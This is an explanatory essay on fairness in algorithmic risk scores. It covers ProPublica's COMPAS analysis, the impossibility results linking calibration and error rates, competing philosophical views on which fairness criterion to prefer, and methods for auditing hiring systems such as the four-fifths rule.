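ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* starts from the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, which journalists obtained under the state's open-records law. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used the tool to decide whom to release, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% contained an error. Defendants counted as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and other minor matters. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated 5 or more as a flag. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had written in its user guide that supervision agencies take more interest in such scores.

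The error analysis covered 7,214 people, including these 6,150:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
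| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its charge on the error rates, where both gaps favor white defendants. White defendants who did not reoffend were about half as likely as their Black counterparts to be flagged, and those who did reoffend were much more likely to go unflagged. Northpointe pointed instead to the last row, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both races. The remaining gap of 4 percentage points favors Black defendants, since flags on white defendants were slightly more likely to be wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that the scores were roughly calibrated by race.

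Raising ProPublica's threshold, which some critics called too low, increases the disparity. When the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

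She also calculated how such gaps could affect sentences. Suppose a court jailed only flagged defendants, each for a year. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average time served would equal the gap in false positive rates multiplied by one year, so Black defendants would serve about 11 weeks more than white defendants. Among those who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 10 weeks more because of the gap in false negative rates.

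### An identity that links the rates

Chouldechova showed that neither side could have had everything it wanted. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the outcome is *pN*, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives (1 − FNR)*pN* true positives. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

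FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With ProPublica's counts, the right-hand side comes to 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 44.8% for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 23.5% for white defendants, as in the table. Every table of this kind obeys the formula, so the match is not specific to COMPAS. A developer can adjust the PPV and the error rates but not the base rate, *p*. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also share both error rates. The one useful exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both sides of the formula zero.

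The formula also shows how much of the disparity comes from the base rates. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. If the two groups had had equal PPVs and false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the white rate. The actual rate was higher, at 1.91 times the white rate, mostly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

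### What forced equality costs

In the lending example, false positive rates are 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The lender could equalize them by raising group B's rate to 20%. It would then flag 16 of the 80 people in group B who repay, along with the same 16 defaulters as before, so group B's PPV would fall from 80% to 50%. Another 12 reliable borrowers would lose their loans, and nobody in group A would gain one. The lender could instead lower group A's rate to 5%, but to keep the PPV at 80%, it would have to miss 80% of group A's defaulters, up from 20%.

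The choices for COMPAS were similar. Chouldechova calculated that if flags had to be equally reliable for Black and white defendants, cutting the Black false positive rate to the white level would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. A court could instead accept unequal PPVs. If both groups had the white error rates, 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. White defendants could then complain that flags were less reliable for them. Chouldechova thought unequal PPVs might be the better choice in at least some cases.

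### The error in ProPublica's data

Many later studies reused ProPublica's files without noticing a mistake in them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. The journalists had collected criminal records up to about April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 had been followed for a full two years. Of the people screened after that date, ProPublica kept only those who had reoffended, which wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%.

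| | Black defendants: original | Black defendants: corrected | White defendants: original | White defendants: corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates hardly change because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its error. Northpointe's defense looks somewhat weaker, though the company had used the same faulty data and also missed the error. In the corrected data, about half of flagged white defendants did not reoffend, and PPV is 6 points higher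 for Black defendants, up from 4. The conflict between the definitions does not shrink either, because the odds of reoffending are about 1.7 times as high for Black defendants, compared with 1.63 times in the original data.

All these figures, however, measure arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the true base rates could be closer together than the recorded ones, or further apart. The identity holds for any recorded outcome, but the numbers to put into it are uncertain.

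### A proof for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their result concerns combining calibration in each group with balance, which is the equivalent for scores of equal error rates.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome, and *y* the average score of those who don't. If scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group must equal its base rate, *p*. So:

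*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*

Moving *px* to the left gives *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* is less than 1, dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). Balance makes *x* and *y*, and therefore the right-hand side, the same in both groups, so the base rates must be equal. The only other possibility is that *x* = 1, which forces *y* to be 0. Everyone who has the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction.

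The calibrated scores given earlier for the lending model illustrate the problem. In group A, defaulters average 68% and people who repay average 32%. Half the group defaults, so the overall average is 50%, which matches the default rate. If group B had the same two averages, its overall average would be 0.2 × 68% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 39%, almost twice its actual default rate of 20%.

The proof applies to any scores, whether they come from a model that calculates the exact risk for every combination of inputs or from a judge who estimates risks by intuition. Better data can help only by bringing predictions close to perfect. Equal base rates make all the conditions achievable, but they don't guarantee a good model, since a lender could then meet every condition by giving all applicants the same score.

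### Why any two of the three conditions conflict

The group definitions reduce to independence, separation and sufficiency. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives short proofs that any two of these conflict when base rates differ.

Independence and separation together require equal refusal rates and equal error rates. Suppose the lender's false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group. It then refuses 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of group A, and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% of group B. Group A contains more defaulters, so any model with equal error rates that flags defaulters more often than non-defaulters will refuse more of group A. The refusal rates match only if the model flags defaulters and non-defaulters equally often, in which case its flags don't help predict who will default.

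No score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. If each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and the scores are distributed the same way in each, then the groups must have the same average risk. This contradicts the assumption that base rates differ. Separation and sufficiency can both hold only if prediction is perfect, by an argument much like the proof above.

Matsui Smola and Smola also measure how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow the gaps between groups. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of defaulters the model flags minus the share of other people it flags measures how well it separates the two. This difference can't exceed the gap in refusal rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates, all divided by the gap in base rates. In the example just given, the model flags 80% of defaulters and 20% of everyone else, a difference of 60 points. The base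 rates are 30 points apart and the error rates are equal, so the refusal gap must be at least 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. It is exactly 18 points, in favor of group B. The lender could halve this gap by approving a random half of all applicants without consulting the model, but it would then catch only 40% of defaulters.

### Accepting small gaps

All these results concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. The effect of allowing small differences is less clear. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* includes a theorem that scores can nearly meet all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, though "nearly" can cover a wide range.

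In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much is possible when the fairness measures need only be roughly equal across groups. They went through combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs in steps of one percentage point and counted those that the identity permits. When the measures had to be exactly equal, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ between groups by up to 10 points, they found 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. They describe base rate differences of 10 to 15 points as common.

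COMPAS falls in that range, with recorded base rates 12 points apart. With the figures for white defendants in ProPublica's table unchanged, the identity would allow a false positive rate of 28.3% for Black defendants, a false negative rate of 52.5% and a PPV of 64.0%, each within 5 points of the white figure. So the difference in base rates did not by itself make a 21-point gap in false positive rates unavoidable. However, the alternative rates would have meant missing over half of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

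A real model may still be unable to achieve a combination that the arithmetic permits. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for lists of people that met all three criteria and in which 30% of those listed were errors. For predicting employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, lists of every size worked. For an exam in Ukrainian, no list worked, even though the base rates were only about 6 points apart, at 4% for girls and 11% for boys. This may be because the identity contains the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), not the difference between base rates. The odds differ by a factor of 1.2 for employment and 2.7 for the exam. When the outcome is rare, a fixed limit on the percentage-point gap between base rates is therefore a poor guide to whether all three criteria can be met.

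Even the successes should be read with caution, because the search used the true outcomes to pick the lists. It shows that a fair list exists among the people in the data, but a lender would have to find that list before knowing who defaults.

A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative gap. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each lending group, with base rates still at 50% and 20%, and the lender flags few of them. In group A it flags 160 defaulters and 40 people who would repay, and in group B it flags 72 and 24. The PPVs are 80% and 75%, the false negative rates 68% and 64%, and the false positive rates 8% and 3%. Every gap is within 5 points, but a borrower who would repay is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

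### Asking for less, or for different things

Applying different criteria to the scores and to the decisions can also avoid the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated and require equal error rates only of the decisions made from them. They give the exact conditions under which suitable scores exist.

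The lending model can illustrate the idea if the lender makes some decisions at random. In group B, the model gives 20 people an 80% risk of default and the other 80 people a 5% risk. Suppose the lender randomly refuses 96% of the high-risk applicants and 16% of the low-risk ones. Group B's error rates both become 20%, the same as group A's, and the scores remain calibrated. But the lender now refuses about 13 people with a 5% risk, and only half of the people it refuses in group B would be expected to default. The conflict is now in the decisions instead of the scores, and applicants are more likely to feel it there.

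*Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) examines which of seven common definitions for yes-or-no predictions can be satisfied together. Five of them each require groups to be equal on one measure: flagging rate, false positive rate, false negative rate, PPV or accuracy. The sixth requires unflagged people in each group to be equally likely to have the outcome, and the seventh requires each group to have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. The paper identifies 12 combinations to which none of the other definitions can be added, seven of them pairs and five of them triples. In general, no four of the definitions can hold together.

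The lending model satisfies three of the seven definitions and fails the other four. In both groups, its PPV is 80%, its false negative rate is 20%, and it produces one false negative for every false positive. The ratio of false negatives to false positives must be the same in both groups because the PPV and the false negative rate together determine it, whatever the base rate.

Defrance and De Bie count a combination of definitions as possible if it leaves room for a range of base rates and a range of results in each group, even if the model does no better than random guessing. They found that a combination can severely limit how well a model performs for one of the groups, depending on the base rates, so their list is better for ruling combinations out than for recommending one.

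Base rates may change in response to a decision rule. If a lender rewards careful borrowing, more people may borrow carefully. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that, when people respond in this way, some rule can equalize error rates and PPVs at the same time, even if the groups face different costs and the decision-maker has different information about each. By Chouldechova's identity, such a rule must also equalize the groups' base rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The proof shows only that such a rule exists in a model of behavior, and a lender that relied on it would need to know how its borrowers react.

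### Passing a checklist

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair by every possible criterion. In their framework, a criterion takes some quantity calculated from each person's data and requires its average to be the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 if the model flags the person and 0 otherwise. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a regulator's list of compatible criteria and still fail one that the list omits, even when base rates are equal.

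The standard is strict because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a failure, including differences that few people would call unfair. Longer lists of criteria do help. When the researchers chose the criteria that captured the most variation in the COMPAS data, two were enough to leave a difference too small to measure. But those criteria were abstract mathematical combinations of the inputs, which would mean little to a defendant who wanted to know why the tool had flagged him.

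## Which definition should take priority?

An imperfect model can't meet every definition of fairness when base rates differ between groups, so anyone who builds or regulates one has to choose. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI policy documents offer little advice on how to choose between competing definitions of fairness. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued for each of the main definitions. Some of them think the choice of definition matters less than what happens to the people a model flags.

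### Calibration

The philosopher Brian Hedden favors calibration, mostly by ruling out the rival criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines a population in which each person is randomly given a weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on each person's label as their risk score and predict heads if it is above 50%.

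Hedden considers this method perfectly fair. It uses the one relevant fact about each person and ignores which room they are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better. It still makes mistakes, because a coin with a 75% chance of heads lands tails a quarter of the time. Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

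| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of all predictions that were wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who got tails | 31% | 48% |

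Hedden tests 11 fairness criteria on a method for predicting coin flips in two rooms, and the method violates all of them except calibration. Calibration holds because coins with a 75% chance of landing heads do so 75% of the time in either room. The impossibility theorems can't explain the violations, since the base rates are equal in the two rooms. If the method is perfectly fair, the ten criteria it violates are not necessary for fairness.

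He briefly argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. A score of 70%, for example, could go with a higher risk in one group than in another. He does not think calibration is enough to make a model fair, and he accepts that violating the other criteria can be evidence that something is wrong.

Hedden agrees that rooms differ from races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and the rooms had no influence on the coins. But he points out that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary.

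Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to comparing people with coins. Tossing a coin many times reveals its chance of heads, but a court can't release the same defendant many times, so COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from what thousands of other people did. Similarly, a car insurer could set a driver's premium from her own driving record or from the accidents of other people of her age and sex. The second method makes her pay for strangers' behavior, which goes against a duty to treat people as individuals. They think the benefits of such predictions can outweigh that duty, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which equalized odds might be the right way to test.

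This reply shows that equalized odds could be the right criterion, not that it is, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion is right. Hedden also has a version of his example without coins, to which their objection doesn't apply. In this version, defendants scored by any calibrated model of reoffending are randomly assigned to two rooms. The model's error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up where, but it would be odd to call the model unfair to the people in one of them. It remains open whether race, which affects people's schooling, income and arrest records, should be treated like a room.

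Calibration may not always be necessary either. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where violating calibration is unfair and another where it is not.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a court wants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write *p* for a defendant's probability of committing a violent crime if released, and *c* for the harm of detaining someone, as a fraction of the harm of one violent crime. If *c* is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one violent crime. The reasoning that gave the lender its 20% threshold also applies here, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose *p* is above *c* and release everyone else, whatever their race.

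They then proved that if the court must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule generally sets a different risk threshold for each group. For example, the court might detain Black defendants with a risk above 20% and white defendants with a risk above 10%. It would then jail a white defendant with a 15% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. Parity between groups therefore requires a court to treat equally risky people differently. US law may forbid such thresholds, but the moral objection to them doesn't depend on the law.

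The coin example shows why one threshold can produce unequal error rates. The threshold was 50% in both rooms. Most people in room A had coins far from 50%, so the method made few mistakes about them, while everyone in room B had a coin close to 50%. Error rates cover everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Someone who saw only the false positive rates of 30% and 40% might wrongly conclude that people in room B faced a lower threshold.

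To measure what parity costs, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained a new model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Both gaps favor white defendants, and removing either one had a price:

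| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because Barenstein later found the follow-up error in the ProPublica files they come from. They also leave out the effects of jail on defendants. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) cites research by Dobbie and colleagues that found detention reduces defendants' crime in the short term but increases it later, with no net effect. If so, the table probably overstates the harm from parity.

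A single threshold is also easy to abuse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each race 20% of defendants reoffend, and anyone with a risk score above 30% is jailed. The official uses Black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants go to jail. American lenders once did something similar, known as redlining, when they judged applicants mainly on their neighborhood, which let them refuse creditworthy members of minorities who lived in poor areas. A single threshold is therefore fair only if the scores make equally good use of what is known about each group.

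### Equal error rates

Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity, the criterion that COMPAS's defenders relied on, is a poor measure of fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. The right treatment also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. For example, a doctor may treat a baby for rabies after a bat is found in the house, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

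A decision rule therefore balances two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. A court would plainly discriminate if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a greater than even chance of guilt to convict Black defendants. Hellman looks for signs of such a double standard by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.8% to 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% to 47.7%). It looks as though the tool's designers worried more about missing a dangerous person if that person was Black.

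Hellman does not treat this as proof, because the ratio also depends on whom the police arrest. Suppose a tool flags 40 of a group's 100 harmless defendants, a false positive rate of 40%. If the police then arrest another 100 harmless people from the group and the tool flags none of them, the rate falls to 20%, though nobody is better off.

She considers an unequal ratio a warning sign and a reason to spend money on checking whether the arrest data are biased. Her objection to compounding past injustice applies even if the data are accurate, and it applies to courts as well as banks. For example, a parole board might compound an injustice by counting childhood abuse against a prisoner because victims of abuse reoffend more often.

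Another argument supports a stricter requirement, that the error rates themselves be equal. If a defendant who would have committed no crime is detained, she loses the same months of freedom whatever share of her group reoffends, and other people's crimes do not make her deserve it. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose as a general principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit and harm. If only future crime can justify detention, people who would not reoffend should all face the same chance of being detained. COMPAS fails this test because its false positive rates differ between groups.

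Nobody can identify these people in advance, and equalizing false positive rates can even increase the number of harmless people in jail. In the Broward estimates, every rule detained the same number of people, but under equal false positive rates those released committed 7% more violent crime. The detainees must therefore have included more people who would have committed no violent crime. A court could avoid this by raising the detention threshold only for Black defendants, but the people it released would then commit still more crime.

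The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose view Hellman discusses, notes that much violent crime occurs within racial groups, so the victims of a Black defendant released by mistake are likely to be Black. He would judge a tool by its net effect on Black people as a whole, including victims. Hellman prefers to compare only the Black and white people whom the tool scores.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is easiest to defend when the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups will commit a crime, but the police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. The records will show base rates of 12% and 8%. A model calibrated to those records will rate the more heavily policed group as one and a half times as risky, and a court that applies the same threshold to both groups will probably detain more of that group's members. Equal detention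 rates would better reflect the fact that the two groups offend equally often.

The worry is older than machine learning. In *Craig v. Boren*, a 1970s case that Hellman recounts, Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited young men's higher arrest rate for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, since the police might arrest drunk young men but escort drunk young women home.

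But biased records justify equal detention rates only if the groups' true rates of offending are also equal, or close to it. If the true rates were 20% and 15%, a court that detained equal shares of each group would replace one distortion with another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses is consistent with victims' reports and self-reported offending. The case for demographic parity is therefore weaker for violent crime than for minor offenses. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson recommends the less drastic remedy of building tools that predict only arrests for serious violent crime.

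### Choosing by how the data arose

Demographic parity suits one particular fault in the data, and other faults may call for other criteria. Anthis and Veitch (2023) formalize this idea in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Counterfactual fairness cannot be observed directly because it involves an imagined version of the person in another group. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it is equivalent to a group condition that can be checked, and that the right condition depends on how group and outcome came to be linked in the data.

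| How the link arose | Example | Matching condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error: group affects whether the outcome is recorded | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
| Selection on label: group and outcome both affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people are both more likely to have lab tests, and the data cover only people with tests | Equalized odds |
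| Selection on predictors: group and the model's inputs both affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for its own customers, whose finances and group both influenced their choice of bank | Calibration |

A counterfactually fair model uses only facts about a person that group membership does not affect. In the policing example, nothing connects those facts to the person's group, so the model must flag both groups at the same rate. In the lab example, the only connection runs through the disease, so among people with the disease, and among those without it, predictions should not depend on group, which is equalized odds. In the bank example, group and repayment are connected only through the financial facts. Once a prediction has taken those facts into account, knowing a customer's group does not help to predict repayment, which is calibration.

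Anthis and Veitch tested this on census income data by adding an artificial protected trait and each kind of bias. With measurement error, an ordinary model was 82.8% accurate on the biased data and 80.3% on unbiased data, while the counterfactually fair model was 77.0% accurate on the biased data and 82.0% on the unbiased data. The fair model's lower accuracy on the biased data was therefore partly a result of testing it against bad records. With selection on label, the fair model gained about one point on unbiased data, and with selection on predictors it gained nothing. The apparent drawback of parity in Broward County could also be partly a result of bad records, to the extent that arrests for violent crime misrepresent the crimes.

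The theorem assumes that group membership has no effect on the true outcome. This excludes some of the hardest cases, such as when Black applicants default more often because discrimination has left them with less wealth. Real data can also have several faults at once, so more than one row of the table could apply. A court's records, for example, may reflect uneven policing and cover only the defendants whom judges released. People who disagree about whether an arrest gap comes from policing or from offending will also disagree about which row applies, but that is a factual question that evidence could help to answer.

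### Changing the decision instead

Green thinks the whole debate is too narrow. Even a risk tool that never made a mistake would send a larger share of Black defendants to jail. Green attributes their higher recorded rates of reoffending mainly to social conditions that past and present discrimination created, not only to biased policing. No fairness metric can address this, because the metrics compare predictions with outcomes at a single decision and take the rest of society as given.

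Green proposes changing what happens before and after the prediction. Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, so it could narrow the gap in risk that makes the definitions conflict. Courts could also make a high score less harmful by detaining fewer people and offering support to those at high risk. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms could still play a part, for instance by helping states clear old criminal records.

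Some of the people Green criticizes agree with part of this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts could send risky defendants to community supervision instead of jail. Hedden compares a fair predictor to a congestion charge that takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. He would keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, and he would likewise often leave the predictor alone and correct the injustice elsewhere.

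Researchers disagree about whether a model itself can be unfair. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that only the use of a model can be unfair, while Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that engineers are responsible for justice in the predictions themselves.

Green's proposals do not remove the need to choose a definition. A judge can't change housing policy, and a company that sells risk scores can't decide how courts use them. Support is also scarce, and someone has to decide who gets it. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied was used to distribute help, yet it still passed over sicker Black patients. When being flagged brings help, the harmful mistake is missing someone who needs it, so false negative rates matter most.

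### Advice for a bail court and a lender

The views lead to different instructions. Green writes about bail, so the advice to lenders in the last row extends his argument.

| View | Bail court | Lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Check that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, and correct the scores if they don't | Make the same check for defaults |
| Single threshold | Weigh the harm of jail against the crime it prevents, and apply one cutoff to everyone | Refuse everyone above the break-even risk, which was 20% in the earlier example |
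| Equal error rates | Give people who would not reoffend the same chance of release in every group, or, on Hellman's milder view, investigate the data when the error ratios differ | Give people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group |
| Demographic parity | Detain equal shares of each group if the gap in arrests comes from policing | Approve equal shares of each group if the gap in recorded defaults is false |
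| Anthis and Veitch | Find out how policing and earlier release decisions shaped the records, then choose | Find out how people came to be in the records; if it was through their finances, use calibration |
| Green | Detain fewer people and support those at high risk | Make refusal less costly, for example by offering a smaller loan |

A calibrated score with a single threshold is easier to defend for the lender than for the court. Lenders record defaults more reliably than the police record crimes, although only for the applicants they accepted. Approving equal shares of each group can also hurt the people it is meant to help, since a borrower who defaults ends up with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender should still check for redlining by testing whether its model separates good risks from bad ones as well in one group as in another.

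A bail court has worse data, and its false positives put people in jail, so it has more reason to investigate a gap in error rates before relying on the scores. It can also raise the detention threshold for everyone. Fewer people in every group would then be wrongly detained, but there would be some additional crime.

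## How is bias measured in systems that decide about real people?

Once a lender or court has chosen a definition of fairness, it must check whether its system meets that definition. Researchers usually do this with an outcome audit, which compares groups using records of the system's past decisions. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor must first make several choices that can change the result.

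An auditor checking hiring software for bias first picks a decision to study, such as the software's recommendation, the invitation to interview or the job offer, and the groups to compare, such as races, sexes or combinations like Black women. The auditor then chooses a measure. Selection rates, which test for demographic parity, require only the decisions, while error rates also require outcomes, such as who turned out to be good at the job. The auditor also decides whether to calculate the gap between groups for one job, one employer or everyone the vendor's software has ever screened. Finally, the auditor tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

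### The four-fifths rule

American regulators compare selection rates using a rule of thumb from the 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces US law against job discrimination. If an employer selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agency generally treats this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate.

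The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 50%, so the employer fails the rule.

To check whether chance could explain a gap, auditors often calculate a *z* statistic. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together:

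*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If the groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In this example it is 3.1, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to luck.

Small samples can make the four-fifths rule misleading. In another EEOC example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The impact ratio is 75%, which fails the rule, but *z* is only 0.5. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%. Even if an employer gave each of these 100 people the same 20% chance of a job, the rule would indicate adverse impact against Black applicants about a third of the time. The EEOC therefore does not assume adverse impact when a single different hire would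 reverse the result, though it may look at hiring over a longer period.

The EEOC relies mainly on the ratio of two groups' selection rates because, if it relied on statistical significance alone, a small firm could treat the groups very differently for years without hiring enough people to prove it.

The ratio can also miss a serious gap when nearly everyone passes. Suppose a check of arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 94%, well above the four-fifths threshold, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The EEOC would count this as adverse impact if the figures came from a large enough sample.

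### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Outsiders rarely see a hiring vendor's decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained almost 4.2 million decisions from pymetrics, whose software screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. Pymetrics then recommended applicants who scored above 50%. The average position received 2,404 applications, so employers probably rejected most applicants who were not recommended without looking at their applications.

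Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the company's results and found no adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they found none either, since the lowest group's rate was 90% of the highest. But employers fill one position at a time, and US guidelines assess each job separately. Position by position, the results looked different:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
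| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
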